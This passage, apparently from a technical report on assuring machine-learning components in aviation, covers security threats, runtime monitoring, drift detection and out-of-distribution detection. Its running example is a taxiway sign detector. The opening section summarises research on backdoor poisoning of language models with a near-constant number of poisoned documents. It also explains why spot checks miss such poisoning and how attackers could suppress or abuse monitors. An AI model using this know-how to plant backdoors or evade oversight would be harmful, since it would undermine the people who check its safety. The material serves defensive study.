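Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much tampering this takes in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed into the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents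 were 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model.

These were language models, and the number may not be 250 for an image network. But if the number for images is similarly constant, spot checks become less useful as a data set grows. An inspector who draws 1,000 images at random from 100,000 has a 92% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned ones. From 10 million images, the chance is about 2.5%, and the inspector would still have to recognise the image as poisoned. The developer has to control every source, because a requirement that 99.9% of the data come from trusted sources would still allow 10,000 untrusted images in a set of 10 million.

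Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A detector that ignores any sign with a certain mark beside it could pass Pai's test on 26,393 approaches, because none of those signs would have the mark. Attackers may also tamper with the test set, for instance by removing the difficult images so that a weak model passes.

Hashes show only that an image has not changed since it was registered, so they do not help if it was already poisoned. This matters most for data from outside suppliers. EASA lets the developer treat a later stage as the origin of such data, provided that the developer clarifies how the source was managed up to that point, so the register could begin at the supplier's delivery. The draft European standard *prEN 18282*, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, also lists poisoning of pre-trained models that developers build on. A hash can confirm that a downloaded network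 is the published file, but not that the publisher's training data were clean.

### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA's general rules on aircraft security concern "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft systems. Attacking a learned component by putting a sticker on a sign involves no electronic interaction, so a developer who read only those rules might overlook this threat. EASA's March 2024 AI guidance adds threats specific to learned components.

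Under Objective IS-01, EASA asks developers to identify the security risks that affect safety, both for the system and for its data sets. It names three types of attack, which are evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks. In evasion, the attacker looks for small changes to an input that greatly change the output. In an oracle attack, the attacker sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare one of the other attacks or to copy the model. EASA also asks for a documented way of dealing with each risk (Objective IS-02) and evidence that it works (Objective IS-03). As an example for poisoning, it mentions STRIP, a technique that overlays other images on an input and checks whether the output stays the same when it should change.

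EASA says that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and that a learned component's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely and securely under attacks that nobody foresaw. Unlike most other requirements in the set, a security requirement can stop being met when somebody publishes a better attack, even if neither the component nor the airport has changed. The developer should therefore set dates for repeating the security tests.

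Some security requirements are already law. According to EASA, two EU regulations on how aviation organisations manage information security became applicable on 16 October 2025 and 22 February 2026. EASA's March 2024 guidance gives data poisoning during development as an example of what organisations will have to manage under them. In September 2026, EASA also suggested that aviation authorities ask applicants how they protected their data sets.

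The joint industry group, run by SAE International and EUROCAE, left information security out of the first issue of ED-324. In July 2025, the EUROCAE working group approved a new subgroup on the subject, whose planned work included analysing gaps in existing guidance. The subgroup's report is still a draft, and its listed title, an assessment of "information security concerns", suggests that it will describe problems more than set requirements. Until it is published, developers have to combine EASA's objectives with existing aircraft security standards.

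### Where security and safety requirements meet

An OOD alarm may catch clumsy attacks, but it is not a security control by itself. It responds to images unlike the training data, and an attacker can look for an altered sign that still resembles that data. Poisoning is even harder to catch this way because the trigger is in the training data, so an OOD detector built from the same data may not flag it.

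Developers must also protect each monitor. An attacker who raises an alarm's threshold can suppress it without changing the model, so the integrity check has to include the monitor's files. An attacker can do as much damage by triggering the OOD alarm if the fallback is to switch off the alert and rely on the crew, because each false alarm then disables the alert. EASA recommends output monitoring with a conventional backup where developers cannot fully explain a model or assure its training, but it does not accept this as a substitute for missing security work.

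Security and safety requirements can conflict when a model needs updating. Suppose a researcher publishes a sticker pattern that hides No Entry signs from this detector. For security, every aircraft needs a corrected model within days, but for safety, the retrained network counts as a new model, and the old test results do not apply to it. Running the stored test images is quick, but the checks on flight hardware and the independent review take longer. If the developers choose the new network partly because it does well on those images, the test is no longer independent, and they need new test images.

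The developer can resolve this by writing two requirements. The first might give the airline 24 hours to switch off the alert on all its aircraft and tell the crews. The second would keep any retrained model out of service until it had passed full verification. This works for the braking system because the pilots' lookout is the main protection. When crews depend on a component, switching it off is also a hazard. The safety assessment then has to weigh that hazard against the risk of an attack, whose probability can't be obtained from a fault tree.

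A failed integrity check raises the same difficulty. When the aircraft is at the gate, the sign detector can report itself unavailable with little consequence. A system that steers the aircraft along the runway after landing can't just stop working when it finds an altered file, so it would have to run the check before the approach begins and keep the files locked from then on.

Official guidance on both points is still being written. According to EUROCAE's *Technical Work Programme* (2025), a joint group with SAE is writing a document on how safety and security activities should interact, and planned to continue this work through 2026. EASA is also revising AMC 20-42, its guidance on assessing security risks in aircraft. The *June 2025 SC 216 Meeting Minutes* (2026) of RTCA, EUROCAE's American counterpart, record that the revision will include guidance on assessing changes but had no planned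 release date.

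## Operational requirements: watching performance and keeping records

A frozen model stays the same while its surroundings change. An airport may replace painted signs with illuminated ones, or a mechanic may refit the camera at a slightly different angle. Operational requirements cover how people run, watch and support the component in service, so that somebody finds out when it no longer works as well as it did in testing.

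A requirement to confirm a sign before the aircraft comes within 66 metres of it is functional, because it concerns the answer itself. A requirement to store that answer with the time and the aircraft's position is operational. A rule that safety staff review the stored answers every month belongs in the airline's manual rather than in either set of requirements, because the developer can verify before delivery only that the review is possible, not that anyone will do it. Each procedure the airline will need should therefore have a supporting requirement on the product, since staff can review answers only if the component stores them.

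### What the system has to measure

Six objectives in EASA's March 2024 guidance add detail to the operational heading. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Objective | What the system must be able to do | Example for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence in the component's output | Send the number of positive answers out of twelve |
| EXP-05 | Monitor that inputs stay within the ODD, in range and in distribution | Check the taxiing speed and count approaches with the sun in the frame |
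| EXP-06 | Monitor that outputs stay within the performance limits | Compare confirmed signs with the airport map |
| EXP-07 | Monitor that confidence stays within its limits | Report a rise in barely confirmed signs |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of the monitoring under EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Store every alarm with its cause |
| EXP-09 | Record what is needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Store answers, alerts and the crew's braking |

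For EXP-04, EASA accepts a confidence figure based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. An image network usually produces a score between 0 and 1 for each image. The score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the images with a score of 0.8 contain a sign. Engineers can check this on labelled test images, but a network can still give a wrong answer with a score close to 1 on a kind of image missing from the test.

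For the sign detector, a simpler figure to monitor is the number of positive answers among the twelve images. Suppose the network detects a real sign in 90% of images and its misses are independent. The binomial formula then gives a weak confirmation, with only 6, 7 or 8 positive answers, on about one approach in 40. If the detection rate falls to 80%, weak confirmations rise to about one approach in five. The component would then miss about 4 signs in 1,000, which is 20 times its limit but too few for most crews to notice. The airline could detect the decline from the weak confirmations without labelling any images. Since real misses are not independent, the developer should take the normal share of weak confirmations from recorded approaches instead of the formula. The count would not reveal a new type of sign that the network never detects.

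EXP-05 covers distribution as well as range. A program can check a range with one reading, but it needs many readings to check a distribution. A range check would miss the change in the earlier low-sun example, where approaches with the sun in the frame rose from one in 500 to one in 50. In a batch of 500 approaches, the expected number with the sun in the frame would rise from one to ten. An alarm triggered by five or more of these approaches would go off falsely in about 0.4% of batches and would catch this change 97% of the time. A fleet that makes 50 flights a day, with two signs per flight, collects 500 approaches in five days.

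### Judging answers without knowing the right one

EXP-06 is harder to meet because the system usually can't check whether an output is correct when the component produces it. Checking would require other equipment on the aircraft that could locate every No Entry sign, which would make the detector unnecessary. The system can directly measure some other aspects of performance, such as the component's response time and the number of images it drops.

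*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic studies and 36 practitioners' sources, such as blogs and white papers. It groups what people monitor into data, model behaviour, operations and infrastructure, and responsible use. Performance and drift receive the most attention and have the most mature tools. The correct answers are often unavailable once a system is in service, so engineers commonly track changes in its inputs or outputs instead of measuring accuracy.

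Sometimes the correct answer becomes available only later, as when an airport survey shows a month afterwards whether a sign stood where the component reported one. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such feedback as delayed or incomplete in many fields. Missing feedback matters as much as late feedback, because crews will probably report false alerts more readily than missed signs.

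People can also label a sample of recorded images. If reviewers check 400 random images of signs, they should easily see a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%, because chance typically moves the measured rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. They would have to choose the images by map position, since choosing those in which the component reported a sign would leave out its misses. A sample of this size is too small to check the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, because that check takes thousands of whole approaches.

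Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make a small number of human labels go further by adding many automatic ones. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error = A + (H − B)

A is the component's error rate on a large set of images, judged by labels from another model. H is its error rate on a small set that people have also labelled, judged by the human labels, and B is its error rate on the same small set, judged by the automatic labels. If A is 4%, H is 7% and B is 5%, the estimate is 4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%. The term in brackets corrects for mistakes in the automatic labels, so the estimate is right on average even if the labelling model is poor.

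The monitor raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment exceeds the upper limit on the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The developer can set in advance the probability that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods with no human labels can offer this guarantee only by making difficult-to-validate assumptions about the model's calibration.

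The guarantee covers false alarms, but it doesn't limit how late a real alarm can be. Suppose a component's error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of 5 points. Even if the monitor measures every error perfectly, the average since deployment does not pass 10% until 50 days after the jump. The developer could restart the average each month, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The human labels must also come from a random sample of current images, or the correction will be biased.

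A second source of information makes it possible to check performance without labelling data. The sign detector can compare its confirmed signs with satellite position and an airport map, as in the illustrative requirement given earlier. A single mismatch doesn't show whether the detector or the other data is wrong. Over many flights, though, repeated mismatches at one airport suggest a map error, while mismatches at every airport suggest a problem with the detector.

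The system can also compare the component's answers with each other. An answer that switches between yes and no during one approach to a sign is suspect, but this check will not catch a network that misses a faded sign in all twelve images. Another check compares different models. If models that agreed in testing now disagree, at least one must be wrong. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one such method, D3M, which needs neither labels nor the training data during monitoring. Its guarantee of detecting a decline in performance depends on assumptions about how the inputs change.

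### Drift tests and their false alarms

Drift tests compare recent inputs with a reference set, usually from training. One widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide a quantity, such as image brightness, into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ (p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>) · ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of recent inputs in bin i and q<sub>i</sub> is the share in the reference set. The index is zero if the shares are identical, and many companies set the alarm at 0.2.

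Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested PSI and four other methods on a public data set of adults' incomes. For 30 simulated days, Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. The average number of days with an alarm fell to about 12 with 150 records, 1.6 with 200 and zero with 300. The false alarms arose largely because, with ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.18 for each quantity, and the test watched up to 14 quantities at once.

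The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did better in the same experiment. It raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30 on average and caught up to 90% of the days with drift when Singh shifted people's ages by as much as 20 years. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, also raised few false alarms but detected almost no drift. Singh concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more drift. This follows from statistical theory, but the detailed results show the same numbers of false alarms with and without the stricter thresholds. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also raised fewer false alarms than expected, since a 5% threshold should produce them on 1.5 days in 30 for a single quantity. A developer should therefore measure false alarms on recordings from the actual aircraft before choosing a threshold.

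A drift alarm can correctly detect a change that has little effect on performance. Snow beside the taxiways changes every image but may leave the detection rate unchanged, while a small change in the red of the signs could lower it sharply. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives a business-data example in which losing a whole group of columns might have little effect, while a short delay in updating one other input could substantially degrade a model. A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to label some recent images, but not to switch the component off.

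A requirement on a drift monitor needs figures for at least three measures: the share of drifts detected, the delay before detection, and the number of false alarms per unit of time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) includes all three. Its measure of delay counts only detected drifts, so a monitor that quickly catches one obvious drift and misses nine others still scores very well on delay. For the sign detector, the requirement might be to detect nine out of ten test drifts of a stated size within 14 days, with at most one false alarm a year across the fleet.

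### Alarms in seconds and trends over months

The requirements should specify who receives each monitoring result, because some results require action before the aircraft reaches the next sign, while others are meaningful only after thousands of flights.

| Time scale | Example | Who acts | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Speed above 30 knots, or an image unlike the training data | Controller and crew | Mark the alert as unavailable and rely on the crew's lookout |
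| Days or weeks | One aircraft has far more weak confirmations than the others | Airline | Clean or realign the camera |
| Months | Weak confirmations rise across the fleet | Developer | Label recent images, then narrow the ODD or retrain |

Warnings to the crew must be rare. The component processes about 9,000 images in 15 minutes of taxiing, so a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would produce about nine false warnings. The same error rate would do little harm in a monthly report, where engineers can subtract the usual number of false flags. Trends belong in that report, because a crew can do nothing about a detection rate that has fallen by two percentage points since spring.

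Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call for an update strategy to be developed before deployment. The strategy sets out how to respond immediately to each kind of alarm, assess its impact, and correct the problem. They also want the system to log evidence that it has violated a requirement, because this evidence would invalidate the safety case on which the system's approval is based.

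### Three uses for the records

EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data, each with its own users. In one, the airline uses the records in its safety management to check whether operations with the system remain safe. For example, it could see whether crews brake when the alert sounds. Operators of some large aeroplanes must already have a flight data monitoring programme, which can include values from the learned component.

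The developer uses records to assess the component's performance in service, for instance by comparing the inputs with the distributions assumed in the ODD. Investigators use them after an accident to reconstruct the order of events. Only accident investigation needs memory that survives a crash and keeps its data for long periods without power. One recording system may serve several uses, and EASA says it is often preferable for the component to send its data to a dedicated recorder.

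Under the guidance, recording should start and stop automatically and continue for as long as the system operates. For routine monitoring, the records should make it possible to detect each deviation from expected behaviour, determine when it happened and how severe it was, and reconstruct the inputs and outputs during that period. After an accident, investigators should also be able to tell when communication between the system and the crew degraded, which may require voice recordings.

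The illustrative requirement given earlier, to store images from the ten seconds before every alert or alarm, is inadequate by this standard. A missed sign may trigger neither, so there would be no images of the component's most important error. Storing every image from 15 minutes of taxiing would take 1.8 gigabytes at 200 kilobytes per image, whereas the answers alone would take about 180 kilobytes at 20 bytes each. A better requirement would store every answer with the time, speed and position. It would also keep images around each alert, each alarm and each place where the map shows a sign, plus a small random sample from everywhere else. Only the random sample is likely to show a sign that is missing from the map and that the detector also missed.

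EASA asks that people entitled to the recorded data have timely and complete access to it, along with the tools and documentation needed to convert it into human-readable form.

### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, a learned component that alerted staff to patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic Systems made the model, and many American hospitals used it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the model was producing spurious alerts after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient population, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the letter's writers chaired the committee.

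Nurses had reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared figures from three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

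These figures don't establish that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients. If the hospitals had sent home only patients without alerts, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to about 14% with no change in the total number of alerts. The extra 410 alerts a day must have come from additional sick patients, more false alerts, or both. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and they note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched.

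Software could have counted the alerts without using diagnoses. In the weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together averaged 863 to 983 alerts a day. The average reached 1,042 in the third week after the first case, so an alarm on the total could have gone off perhaps a week before Michigan acted. The committee would still have needed clinicians to judge whether the alerts were wrong.

The model also had faults that the pandemic did not cause. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports that, in independent testing, the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it and had low sensitivity, so it missed many cases. A drift test would not have detected these faults, because it only checks for changes over time.

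Slower changes are harder for staff to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. Nurses would not notice this from one shift to the next, but comparing the model's predictions with diagnoses each year would reveal it.

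A change in equipment can have the same effect as a change in patients. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital changed its records software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The paper recommends that a committee track planned changes while clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. Similarly, an airline's engineers could track changes to a camera's software while its crews report predictions that seem wrong to them.

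Monitoring of clinical AI remains inconsistent. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored such systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that direct evidence on monitoring in live use is still limited. Medicine therefore provides good evidence that deployed models need monitoring, but much less evidence of which monitoring methods work.

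### What to specify before the design is fixed

Developers often turn to monitoring late. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mayo Clinic team founded in 2019 released 17 algorithms into the clinic's radiology practice and only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. A hospital can often add a monitor to its servers after release, but adding one to an aircraft may require new wiring, a larger computer and another round of verification.

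Developers have to arrange access to other sensors first, because the comparison with the airport map works only if the component receives the aircraft's position, and adding that input later changes the interface with neighbouring systems. Some monitors also read values from inside the network. A developer who buys a sealed component can read those values only if the contract provides for it.

Computing time is just as hard to add. At ten images a second, the computer has 100 milliseconds for each. If the detector uses 70 of them, the remaining 30 are too few for a monitor that runs a second network of the same size. Storage needs a similar calculation, and the airline needs a way to get several gigabytes a day off each aircraft.

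The developer must also save reference data at approval, including the distribution of inputs and the normal share of weak confirmations. If engineers reconstruct this data after a year of service, they may mistake a decline that has already happened for normal performance.

Labelling images from operations requires an agreement between the airline, which holds the images, and the developer, which needs them. Their contract should state how many images people will label each month, who will label them and how quickly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that procurement and governance arrangements set out how a system's provider and its user divide monitoring duties. In September 2026 EASA suggested that aviation authorities ask applicants to describe their post-deployment monitoring before discussing detailed routes to approval, when such arrangements are still easy to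 change.

Not every component needs all of these measures. A second network might not be worthwhile for an alert whose failure is minor, but a record of every answer takes up only a few hundred kilobytes per taxi operation and makes most later investigations possible. When a developer reuses a component, EASA lets the developer reuse some evidence from the previous project, but it applies EXP-04 to EXP-09 again for every type of change it lists. A new aircraft may have a different camera position, routes and recorder, so the old monitoring limits may no longer be suitable.

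## What out-of-distribution detection detects, and how well

A fall in the detection rate shows up over many flights, but an OOD detector has to judge each image separately, within a tenth of a second, and without knowing whether the model's answer is right. How well it does depends partly on whether engineers want it to find images that show conditions outside the ODD, images that are unlike the training images, or images that this particular network gets wrong. An image can have any one of these properties without the other two, though people often treat them as the same.

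### Three boundaries

Hodge and colleagues draw the world as a large region, the ODD as a smaller region inside it, and what the model has learned as a still smaller region inside the ODD. The learned region leaves a margin of the ODD uncovered because the developers lacked data for some conditions. It also has holes where the data were adequate but the training did not work. Hodge and colleagues count the margin, the holes and everything outside the ODD as OOD.

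Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw the regions differently. Inside the ODD they place an in-distribution region, which contains inputs like the training data. A third region, the model scope, partly overlaps it. They take this idea from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, who define the scope of a model *f* as

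D<sub>f</sub> = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. An input is out of model scope if the model gets it wrong. Where the scope extends beyond the in-distribution region, the model copes with unfamiliar inputs. Where it falls short, the model makes mistakes on familiar ones.

The diagrams therefore differ on the holes, which Hodge and colleagues call OOD and Dario and colleagues call in-distribution errors. A requirement to "detect all OOD inputs" would include many of the model's everyday mistakes under the first usage but not the second. Requirements are easier to write from Dario and colleagues' version because each boundary has its own test. Engineers compare the conditions with the ODD, the input with the training data, and the model's answer with the correct one.

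Four cases show how the boundaries differ. The first two, from Hodge and colleagues, involve a traffic sign detector in a car sold in Europe.

| Case | Outside the ODD? | Unlike the training data? | Does the model get it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese traffic sign | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| A rare European sign with only a few training images | No | Arguably | Probably |
| A foggy image that the model reads correctly | Only if the ODD excludes fog | Yes, if the training images had no fog | No |
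| An ordinary image that the model misreads | No | No | Yes |

Even the Chinese stop sign is an ambiguous case. It is a red octagon, so a European detector might well recognize it, although the detector's developers never promised that it would.

The rare sign is harder to classify as in or out of distribution, because "unlike the training data" has two meanings. The sign is unlike most of the training images, but it comes from the same distribution, with a low probability. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use "anomaly detection" for the search for unusual inputs and "OOD detection" for the search for inputs from a different distribution. The rare sign needs attention for safety whichever term is used.

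An OOD detector that rejects the foggy image discards a correct answer. Nothing about the misclassified ordinary image is unfamiliar, so the detector should accept it and miss the error. Such errors are common enough to matter. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

### Two kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list several causes, including a blurred camera, a worn mounting that vibrates, more rain than the designers expected, and a program that receives a temperature in Fahrenheit when it expects Celsius. The sign detector would face covariate shift if an airline trained it on daytime images and then used it at night.

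Semantic shift is a change in the content of the scene. In the usual example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. Dario and colleagues also count new features of familiar objects and unusual interactions between them as semantic shift, so No Entry signs made of LEDs would probably qualify.

Guérin and colleagues point out that a classifier can't be right about an object of a new class, because the correct label is not among its options. This applies only partly to the sign detector, which can output "no". If an airport puts up a new kind of red advertising board, "no" is the correct output even though the network has never seen such a board.

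The two shifts call for different responses. Li and colleagues argue that under mild covariate shift, users often want the model to handle the new inputs, not just flag them. An airline would prefer a sign detector that works in light fog to one that switches off. When the scene contains something the developers never considered, the model can seldom handle it, so an alarm is more useful.

### How the detectors work

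Nearly all detectors calculate a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ in whether they calculate the score from the input, the numbers inside the network or the network's output.

An autoencoder is a common way to check the input. It consists of two networks, one that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train them together on the same images as the main model, to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

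error(x) = Σ (x<sub>i</sub> − x̂<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the value of pixel i in the original image and x̂<sub>i</sub> is its value in the rebuilt one. The short list cannot hold every detail, so the networks learn to preserve what the training images have in common. If a new image has a large error, it probably lacks those common features. The method may miss a plain grey image of dense fog, which could be easy to rebuild even if it is unlike the training images. A simpler monitor, without an autoencoder, checks whether properties such as brightness are within the range found in the training images.

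Other detectors use the features, which are the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its answer. The best-known feature score is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Engineers run the training images through the finished network and record the list of features z that one chosen layer produces for each image.
2. For each class c they calculate the average list, μ<sub>c</sub>. They also calculate one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together.
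3. For each new image, the monitor calculates its squared distance from the nearest class average:

   d(x) = min<sub>c</sub> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)

4. It raises an alarm if d(x) exceeds the threshold.

The matrix scales the distance by how much the features normally vary. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A difference of 5 from the average in the first feature adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 25. Related methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or record the range of each feature and reject anything outside these "boxes".

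Output scores are the cheapest. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into values that add up to 1:

p<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>l<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>l<sub>j</sub></sup>

The softmax score is the largest of these values, and a low one suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the logits directly:

E(x) = −ln Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>l<sub>j</sub></sup>

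A high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. If the logits for "sign" and "no sign" are 10 and 5, the softmax score is 0.993 and the energy is about −10. If the logits are 5 and 0, the energy rises to about −5, but the softmax score is still 0.993 because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy score can therefore reflect a weaker overall response from the network even when the softmax score is unchanged.

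Dario and colleagues would call only the input methods OOD detection. They class feature and output methods as out-of-model-scope monitors, because when features or outputs look strange, an engineer can't tell whether the image was unusual or the network misread an ordinary one. They want developers to judge these monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. Most researchers still call all of these methods OOD detectors and test them on unfamiliar images.

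### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. A stricter threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

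An aircraft's monitor will have only one threshold, though. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems trained by trial and error, found that some detectors with a useful AUROC for certain kinds of anomaly still performed poorly at a fixed threshold. Many papers therefore also report FPR95, which has two meanings. In most image research, "positive" means ordinary, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, "positive" means anomalous, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches at least 95% of anomalies. A developer who copies an FPR95 figure into a specification should state which definition applies.

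The image benchmarks below use the first meaning, so their miss rates are all measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, the sign detector would raise about 450 false alarms in 15 minutes of taxiing.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor for each boundary on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The images came from LARD, a public data set made largely with Google Earth. The ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft within a cone-shaped approach path between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (64%) met the limits on position and angle, and the researchers removed the rest. So a data set can extend well beyond the ODD, although both diagrams show it inside.

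They then trained a small, fast object detector, YOLOv5-n, on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported one that did not exist, or drew a box that matched the true one too loosely.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the approach cone. The OOD monitor calculated each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values from the network's last layer before the output with boxes drawn around the values from correct detections on the training images.

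The researchers used three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. The availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
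|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out of model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors. Their combined gain is not far below the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues see as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. But monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 3.9% instead of 4.1%. With all three monitors running, 17.7% of the answers that got through were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The out-of-model-scope monitor alone achieved most of that improvement and reduced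 availability by about a fifth as much as all three together.

This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions of use whether or not the network is right. The OOD monitor was also deliberately simple, so its result is weak evidence of how well the best available methods work.

In a second experiment, the researchers altered the same images with fog, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of blur, at three strengths each. The table shows four of the fifteen combinations, with the monitors' results converted into shares of the wrong or right answers.

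| Damage | Network's error rate | Errors the OOD monitor caught | Correct answers the OOD monitor rejected | Errors the out-of-model-scope monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Lightest noise | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% | 12% |
| Heaviest noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The OOD monitor caught nearly every error in heavy fog because it rejected nearly every image, including most of the 71% that the network read correctly. With the frosted-glass blur, it rejected about as many images as it did undamaged ones, although the network's errors almost doubled. This blur presumably changes the four measured properties too little to trigger a rejection. The out-of-model-scope monitor did worst in the heaviest noise, when a monitor was most needed. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor relies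 on the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too.

They consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such damage is rare. That is reasonable for a failing camera but less reasonable for fog, when pilots would most want help finding the runway. The written ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor can't check for it because it receives no weather data, so foggy images pass. Dario and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

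### Why a perfect OOD detector would still miss errors

Guérin and colleagues had already asked how many errors an OOD detector would catch if it never made a mistake. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar images and used two types of network, for 54 tests in all. The unfamiliar sets covered new classes, covariate shift and deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could use those labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector.

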